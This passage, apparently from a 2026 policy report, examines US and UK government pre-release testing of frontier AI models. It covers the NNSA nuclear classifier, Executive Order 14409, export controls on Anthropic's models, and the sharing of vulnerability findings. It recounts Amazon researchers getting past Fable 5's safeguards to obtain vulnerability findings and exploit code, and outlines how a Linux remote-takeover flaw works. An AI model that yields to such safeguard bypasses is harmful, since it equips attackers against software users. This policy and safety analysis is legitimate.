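Less is public about the part governments played. UK AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before release, alongside Frontier Design and METR, but Help Net Security doesn't mention whether UK AISI's work included biology. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names only Frontier Design and METR among the outside evaluators. Anthropic's earlier *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 and *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 each have a section on red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) with CAISI, the US centre. These sources don't rule out further government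 tests that Anthropic and the agencies kept private.

Executive Order 14409 doesn't settle who should make these decisions in biology, because its classified threshold covers only cyber capability. CAISI's task list includes evaluating biological and chemical risks, but it doesn't set a threshold for action. The biological thresholds described above are Anthropic's own, and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested that model's biological capabilities under its own Preparedness Framework.

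### The nuclear classifier

Government knowledge made a more visible difference in nuclear testing. Anthropic says that in April 2024 it became the first frontier developer to work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the Energy Department's laboratories on evaluating its models. That October, President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

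NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. Anthropic hasn't said what the staff got the models to reveal. But the exercise led to a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic.

Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. The company couldn't share its customers' conversations with NNSA, and NNSA couldn't share its secrets, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic generated more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop, and NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the test.

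In the published results, from August 2025, the classifier detected 94.8% of harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and was 96.2% accurate overall. Its only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed, and these made up 3.8% of all prompts, so nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. That leaves only about 80 harmless prompts. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless prompts would still have a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them.

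This matters because harmful conversations are rare in real use. If 100 of every 100,000 nuclear conversations were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would catch about 95 dangerous conversations and flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's real traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged conversations about the news. Another system, which summarised groups of flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

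Anthropic could have built a filter for nuclear questions on its own, but it needed nuclear weapons experts to tell it which signs to look for and to confirm that its labels were right. The company planned to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA. The same method could work for parts of biology, but many more people have legitimate reasons to ask about viruses than about nuclear weapons, so a filter there would have to separate dangerous requests from far more ordinary research.

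## What does the 2026 executive order ask, and how voluntary has it been?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks developers to let the government examine the models most capable of cyberattacks before outside organisations get them. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out compulsory licensing. Yet ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic took both offline worldwide. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its own new model to customers the government had approved.

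### The text of section 3

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the testing scheme. It gave the Treasury secretary and the directors of the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a test and a framework for using it.

The test is a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The same officials had to choose a threshold, and a model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy at the White House), the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Defense Department officials. It is not entirely clear from the wording whether the NSA director also has the final say on the threshold.

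Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. It can also work with officials to choose the trusted partners that receive the model early.

The order attaches no duty to the label "covered frontier model", but a developer can't refuse the label. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, made this point in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026): "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The NSA shares its assessments only "as appropriate", so a company might not learn that its model has been labeled. The NSA can hardly test an unreleased model that the developer hasn't shared, so an unwanted label would probably come after launch.

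Section 3 ends with a clause saying that nothing in "this section" authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The clause only rules out using section 3 as the source of a licensing power. Officials keep whatever powers they have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer under pressure couldn't sue on the basis of the clause.

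### Thirty days before what?

The order counts the 30 days back from the date when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which implies that the government is the first such partner. The government gets the model first, then selected organisations, then the public. Many reports, including the Associated Press article *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

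Suppose a developer plans to give a model to its trusted partners on 1 July and to everyone on 1 August. Under the order, the government could have it from 1 June, 30 days before the partners. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, the government's access would start on 2 July, a day after the partners', and its testers could not warn the developer before other organisations got the model.

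Thirty days of access is also a maximum, so a developer that offers two days still complies with the order, which doesn't require it to wait for the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also pointed out that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems would make those systems a target.

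### From Mythos Preview to the signing

Claude Mythos Preview led to the order. Anthropic announced the model in April and kept it from general release because of its hacking ability. The company shared it with about 150 organisations involved in cyber defence so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them.

Only some federal agencies had access to the model. On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using it even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic. Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary to discuss the model's use in government. By late April, CAISI also had access but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

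In May the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The White House had a draft order ready for signature on 21 May, with a 90-day window for government access. Trump dropped it hours before the ceremony, telling reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, had reportedly led the opposition to the draft. The version that came out on 2 June cut the window to 30 days. Sacks called this a "game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying their releases.

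### Anthropic's models, 9 June to 1 July

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

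On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees and others living in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report reprinted in The Straits Times. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

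The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

Anthropic argued that the technique gave attackers nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk that other public models didn't already pose.

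The government has not responded with a technical case, though it may have had other concerns. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That report relies on a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5, which had more safeguards, stayed offline. It helps explain this order of clearance that officials knew who would be using Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5 was for anybody.

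Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

In a post quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Mythos 5 remained limited to a few American organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government on adding more.

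### OpenAI's model, 24 June to 9 July

The government asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 but issued no legal order. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of partners and would be "approving access customer by customer". Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office, and calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

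OpenAI complied two days later, releasing GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller versions to roughly 20 customers. It had planned an open launch, and Altman publicly called the change "bad news". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users who need them, including cyber defenders. It accepted the limits as the best way to get to a broad release within weeks.

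CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions, according to Quartz (2026). The limits ended on 9 July, after the administration approved a general release. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part.

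GPT-5.6 therefore went to the government, then to partners, then to the public, which is the sequence described in the executive order. But the order's framework didn't exist yet, and there is no public sign that the NSA had designated the model a covered frontier model, so officials seem to have been improvising.

### The legal authority for the controls

Lutnick's letter relied on export law, not on the executive order. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department tell an individual company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of its product reaching military intelligence services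 in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for seeing a risk. But it considers the use of these powers unprecedented in three respects:

- Commerce may have treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology for the first time.
- The department had consistently advised, in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let it regulate remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked the power.
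- The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered every foreign national in the world.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The controls ended 18 days after they began, so a court had much less reason to decide the question.

Export controls were also a poor fit for the problem. An American could have used Amazon's technique as easily as a foreigner, but the letter didn't restrict Americans. They lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users.

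Hoefer worries more about the precedent. When officials make policy through individual enforcement actions, their decisions can add up to a rule without the public consultation that normally comes first. CyberScoop reported that Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions but complained of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

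### The confidential framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finished the framework, but gave no immediate details of how the government would measure hacking ability or report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting about the tests the next day.

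One rule did become public. On 4 August the White House told developers that the programme would exclude models with public weights, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The same day, Cairncross told a security conference that the administration wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source models.

The exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds, because a warning is too late once the weights are public. The administration may have wanted to avoid slowing American competitors to DeepSeek and Moonshot.

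There has been little news since then. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted access to "all the models" and that many conversations with developers were under way. He didn't name the companies or say whether any had supplied an unreleased model, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). "Access" could mean testing models for dangerous abilities or using them for the agency's own work.

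In September, Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive". This is the clearest public sign that a developer has used the new arrangements. Neither the developer nor the government has to publish results or even say that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the NSA nor any company appears to have publicly named a covered frontier model.

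The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has been able to read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to UK AISI. In November the White House was still withholding key documents about the framework.

On 2 December, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement on codebreaking. American developers had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that they pose no immediate and widespread threat, but didn't identify the affected systems. Developers are evidently telling the government about some very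 sensitive findings, though it is unknown whether the classified benchmark had any connection to these discoveries.

### Who tests, and who decides?

On paper, NIST has a small role. The officials who built the benchmark and the framework had to consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, but the NSA director doesn't have to consult NIST before making a determination. The law firm Ropes & Gray considers it significant that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, leads in judging commercial products. It adds that foreign developers may hesitate to hand their models to an American spy agency.

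In June and July, CAISI did much of the practical work, testing Fable 5's safeguards and evaluating GPT-5.6, while Lutnick and the White House made the decisions. The NSA's benchmark was not yet due, so this division of work may have changed since.

On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's cybersecurity expertise but argued that CAISI had earned the trust of the leading developers.

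The two agencies work together. The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center helped write the October practices for incidents with AI agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. When Altman discussed the Astra review in September, he stressed close engagement with the "safety institutes" in the US and Britain, which suggests that the American institute was still involved. No agency has confirmed how the work is divided, but most likely the NSA runs the classified benchmark and decides on the label, while CAISSI does additional testing and handles biological and chemical risks.

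### The NSA's double role

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. If the threshold is too high, dangerous models will escape review, and if it is too low, reviewers will waste their limited time on harmless ones.

The Federation proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while agencies with security clearance keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't take money from the developers whose models they would assess. But they work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of developers such as OpenAI.

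The NSA also wants these models for its own use. It is using versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. Three days after signing the executive order, Trump issued a memorandum directing agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national-security staff. NSA staff know better than almost anyone what a capable attacker could do with a model. But the agency also has reasons, unrelated to protecting the public, to want a model early and to keep quiet about what it can do.

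### Does the framework need to be secret?

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Models could train on published questions, and some questions might reveal software flaws that only the NSA knows about.

Cairncross also argued in August that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had completed its process, and he called for a flexible structure in which companies and officials exchange information quickly. Recent cyber testing partly supports his argument, since UK AISI's older tests became too easy for the best models within months.

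Neither argument explains why the framework is confidential. The order calls for a classified benchmark but not a classified framework. The government could publish how long reviews last, who makes the decisions, how it protects a company's model and how a developer can object, without revealing any test questions. It could also revise a published procedure as quickly as a secret one, because no statute fixes either. Officials could remove any commercial terms that developers want kept private. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked the White House to publish the framework.

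### Is a request backed by export controls voluntary?

In August, Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. He sees the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every developer, and thinks OpenAI took note of them. He also fears that officials working in secret could give one political party early access or hold back a competitor of a favoured company. But he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

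Conner says the controls starkly contradict the order's promise not to create a licensing requirement. They did go against the spirit of that promise, but legally it covers only section 3 of the order, and Commerce imposed the controls under a different law.

The Anthropic case is weaker evidence for his claim that the administration punishes companies for refusing its requests. Anthropic had let government testers examine Fable 5 before release, and the administration imposed the controls anyway, which showed other developers that cooperating wouldn't protect them.

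The pressure on OpenAI is easier to see. The request came twelve days after Commerce showed that it could force a competitor's product off the market overnight. OpenAI said publicly that it disliked the process and was complying because this was the best route to a full release. It could have refused and challenged any resulting controls in court. It might have won, because the legal basis was weak, but it would probably have lost weeks of sales first, while it was exploring a stock-market listing. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got the newest models: "No law. No process. No oversight."

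Submitting a model for testing is still more voluntary than delaying its release. OpenAI and Anthropic had been giving the institute access since 2024, long before anyone threatened them with export controls. They also get useful expertise in return. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power for the testers. The timing suggests pressure, but Anthropic had already been cooperating for nearly two years.

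For a few weeks in June and July, officials effectively decided when Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 could reach the public, which was licensing in practice, whatever its legal form. Anthropic thinks the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

It is unclear whether officials still exercise this kind of control under the August framework. The best evidence that they don't would be a developer that declined a review, or released a model over the government's objections, without consequences, but no such case is publicly known.

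## Who learns the results, and who gets the models early?

When a government tests a model, the testers and the developer learn the results first. Other agencies, rival developers, operators of power grids and hospitals, allied governments and the public may learn some of them later, mostly through voluntary channels. Some organisations get the model before the public does, so they can repair their own systems.

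### Inside the US government

AISI founded the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) on 20 November 2024 to bring other agencies' specialists into its work. AISI chairs the taskforce, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies had people on the taskforce.

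The members develop evaluation methods and assess risks together, and run red-teaming exercises. Their work covers nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological and cyber risks, critical infrastructure, and conventional military capabilities, which CAISI's 2025 task list doesn't mention. An expert from a nuclear laboratory who takes part in a test sees the model's answers directly instead of relying on a summary. NIST hasn't explained which agencies see which results, or what they may do with them.

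### Between rival developers

A trick that gets past one company's safeguards may also work on a competitor's model, so developers have a reason to warn one another. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share such warnings. By June 2026 all six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) were parties to it, according to Meserole, the forum's director.

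The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists three kinds of information that the agreement covers. The first is flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data). The second is threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as developing weapons or acting autonomously.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had exchanged all three. Its *Progress Update* mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The forum also used the shared material to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The report gives no counts and no example of a problem that a warning had prevented, so it is evidence that the channel exists and that companies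 use it, but it doesn't show how much the channel helps.

xAI, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, isn't in the forum, so a warning could reach most of the industry and miss it. The forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

### Reporting incidents to governments

The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warned in May against treating this kind of exchange as incident reporting. Companies share information to help one another prevent harm, often before anything has gone wrong. Incident reports typically go one way, from a company to an authority, within a set period after the event. A system designed for both purposes might collect too much information to act on, or too little for proper oversight.

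Voluntary reporting worked poorly after the breach of the Australian health portal. OpenAI waited until the month after its discovery, then wrote to a public government mailbox. With an agreed contact and a deadline, the right officials would probably have learned of the breach sooner. The October practices from CAISI, the NSA and CISA cover reporting, but companies don't have to follow them. The British government plans to examine how companies can identify and report near misses as well, according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*.

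### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Models now find software flaws faster than people can sort through them. Executive Order 14409 therefore gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse must coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real and set priorities for fixing them (Federal Register, 2026).

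The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. The Treasury Department houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. A senior official quoted by Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, said it would stop organisations from wasting effort on the same flaws. Engineers from industry and government would then decide together which flaws to fix first.

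Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that at the launch the administration hadn't specified who would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* adds that nobody had explained how long findings would stay among participants, or whether a software company could warn its own customers. The White House also declined to name the participating companies.

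There is little public evidence on whether Gold Eagle works. The White House announced that the programme had begun taking in and ranking flaws but didn't say how many it had received or helped to fix. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported in August that experts thought the government's promises were overblown, though they said the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Two days after Trump signed the order, Meserole had urged Congress to strengthen existing channels before building new ones, because people already trust the existing ones.

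### One Linux flaw from report to patch

A lot can go wrong between the discovery of a software flaw and its repair. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers, that lets an attacker take over some servers remotely without logging in. The flaw, CVE-2026-98432, has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and dates back to version 4.4, released in 2016.

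When a server accepts a connection that uses certain rare options, Linux stores those options in memory. It can release that memory while another processor core is still reading it. An attacker who gets their own data into the released space at the right moment can influence what the system does next. The timing is tricky, but a failed attempt only drops the connection, so the attacker can keep trying.

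Xinyang Ge, a researcher at Anthropic, reported the flaw, and Claude wrote a working attack that takes full control of a server. It is unclear from Hackaday's account whether Claude also found the flaw. The attack works on servers that accept "multipath" connections, which use several network routes at once. Few administrators choose this feature, but some common software turns it on by default. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers reachable over multipath connections.

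The repair changes four lines of code so that Linux waits for every reader to finish before it releases the memory. Linux's developers published it in mid-October. But most organisations get Linux from a distributor such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, which has to prepare its own update. On 31 October both still listed their versions as vulnerable. By then Hutchins had seen scans that appeared to be looking for this flaw, though there was no sign of mass attacks.

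Anyone can read changes to Linux's code, so attackers could also use the repair to locate the flaw. In the usual practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developers privately, distributors get advance notice under an embargo, and the details are published when updates are ready. If everyone gets the details at once, attackers can start working on an exploit while organisations are still waiting for an update.

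Embargoes have no legal force, and AI has made breaking them more harmful. Hackaday reported in October that the time from the publication of a flaw's details to a working attack had shrunk to hours. That month, news of a flaw called php2shell leaked a day early. According to the internet company Akamai, a researcher then published a reconstruction before a patch existed, and attempted attacks began before most administrators knew of the problem.

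The number of flaws is another difficulty. In mid-October, OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model produced 948 working attacks that give an ordinary user full control of a machine. The run cost about $1.2 million, or nearly $1,300 per attack. OpenAI began reporting the bugs to the kernel's developers, starting with the most critical. During the ten-day scan, others patched just over 100 different bugs of this type. At that pace, fixing the bugs OpenAI found would take about three months if each attack used a separate one.

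### Who gets a model early

Releasing a model that can find such flaws can expose them to attackers unless its safeguards hold, so developers sometimes give defenders a head start. According to Meserole, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber both aim to help vetted security specialists find and repair weaknesses faster. They also make advanced models available for protecting critical infrastructure. OpenAI introduced its programme in February 2026 and announced an expansion in April, the same month Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders.

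Meserole gave no results for either programme. The British government has published some figures for similar work on its own systems. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that AI Minister Kanishka Narayan said in October that frontier AI had helped to find and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities in two pilots. He also said the government's central monitoring service had cut the time to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight. His figures don't separate AI's contribution to the faster fixes from that of other changes, but they suggest that a well-organised defender can use a head start of a few weeks.

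A short head start helps less with software that many organisations share. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected customers for 13 days in the summer. The two Linux distributors took longer than that to release a four-line fix that already existed.

Executive Order 14409 lets the government help choose these trusted partners. The stated aim is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). In a separate clause, the White House tells agencies to help state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

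Small operators need the help. Meserole pointed out that many of them weren't worth a skilled attacker's time in the past, but automation lets attackers target them with little effort. Yet a rural hospital may have nobody who can run a frontier model or rewrite the hospital's software, so it would probably gain more if the companies that supply its systems had early access than if it had access itself.

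The Federation of American Scientists objects that the government has published no criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can judge whether an organisation qualifies. It proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organisation does, which would also make favouritism easier to detect. Early access is commercially valuable. After the Heartbleed flaw became public in 2014, a few companies that had received advance notice of it advertised that they were already safe, while Linux distributors were unprepared.

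The government could publish its criteria for choosing partners without naming them. Officials could fairly keep the names secret, at least for a while, because attackers could use a list of partners to choose targets. Officials could also object that they need to move fast, so the government could add an exception for emergencies.

### What discourages sharing

Even companies that want to share findings face legal risks. Antitrust law makes competitors wary of discussing unreleased products, and the Frontier Model Forum had to set up legal procedures before its members could exchange anything. Export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague as an export, even inside the United States. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under both laws.

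Meserole also wanted to know when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to the government. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, but a company can't know in advance how an agency or a court will apply the exemption. The Trade Secrets Act punishes officials who leak such information. It can also stop them from warning one developer about a weakness found in another's model, unless the developer of that model agrees or another law allows it.

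Classification adds another barrier, because engineers at a water company seldom have security clearances. Someone has to rewrite a classified finding in unclassified form before those engineers can use it, as the National Nuclear Security Administration did when it prepared its list of warning signs for Anthropic.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces some of these risks by protecting companies from certain lawsuits, antitrust claims and public-records requests when they share information about cyber threats. But National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* reports that, when Gold Eagle launched, the core protections were authorised only until 30 September 2026, so companies deciding whether to join were assured of only eleven weeks of protection. The law was also written for cyber threats, so it is doubtful that it covers a finding about a model's biological abilities.

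Companies may also fear what the government will do with a finding. Amazon and Anthropic had both signed the forum's agreement, which covers jailbreaks, yet Amazon took its finding about Fable 5 to officials, and export controls followed. Developers that saw this may be less willing to let competitors examine their models.

### The dispute over British access

A British minister told the House of Lords in June that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to the American models Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 1 September, however, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. ITPro described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

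On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official quoted by Mint said the White House wanted to review the models and secure US systems before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

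UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. This doesn't necessarily contradict the official, because the request concerned the order of testing and OpenAI had also submitted the model for American review. Anthropic, by contrast, kept Mythos 5.1 from every foreign organisation even after launch. ITPro reported that British officials who spoke to the Financial Times suspected a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

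The American reason makes some sense, because a model that can break into networks is dangerous in anyone's hands, and each additional copy or login is another chance for a leak. But if the developer doesn't move its release date, every day the Americans spend testing leaves the British one day less. Shorter British testing could weaken the checks on the model, since UK AISI has found vulnerabilities that developers later listed in their own safety reports.

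On 12 October, Narayan announced that Britain had kept its access to the most powerful models before release, after talks in Scotland and at the United Nations with the US government and developers. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* called this a reversal by Washington. According to The Indian Express, British ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

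The arrangement appears to have held so far. Help Net Security reported that UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. OpenAI said the institute also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, as TRT Haber reported in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

### Warning the public

Britain also issues public warnings based on test results, while US officials have told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. In April the UK government wrote an open letter to business leaders about UK AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, warning that the cyber capabilities of AI models were accelerating even faster than expected.

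The prime minister received the results for GPT-6.2 Astra first. UK AISI published them on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model to customers with its safeguards in place. Alongside the findings, the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, take old systems offline if they can't be patched or monitored, and deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", as Infosecurity Magazine reported. An organisation can install an update that quickly only if its supplier has one ready.

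## What can voluntary testing guarantee, and what can it not?

Voluntary testing has found serious weaknesses in AI products, and the companies have fixed them. It can't guarantee that a developer will submit its next model, allow enough time for the test or act on a bad result. These choices depend on whether testing serves the developer's interests, which can change as soon as a competitor releases a better model.

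### Weaknesses found and fixed

The best public evidence comes from two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two previously unknown weaknesses that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. A skilled attacker could have used them to take control of that computer during a session and pose as the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed both weaknesses within one business day of CAISI's report.

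UK AISI worked on the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons. Between May and August 2025, it sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by changing its products, how it enforces its rules and how it trains its filters. According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end.

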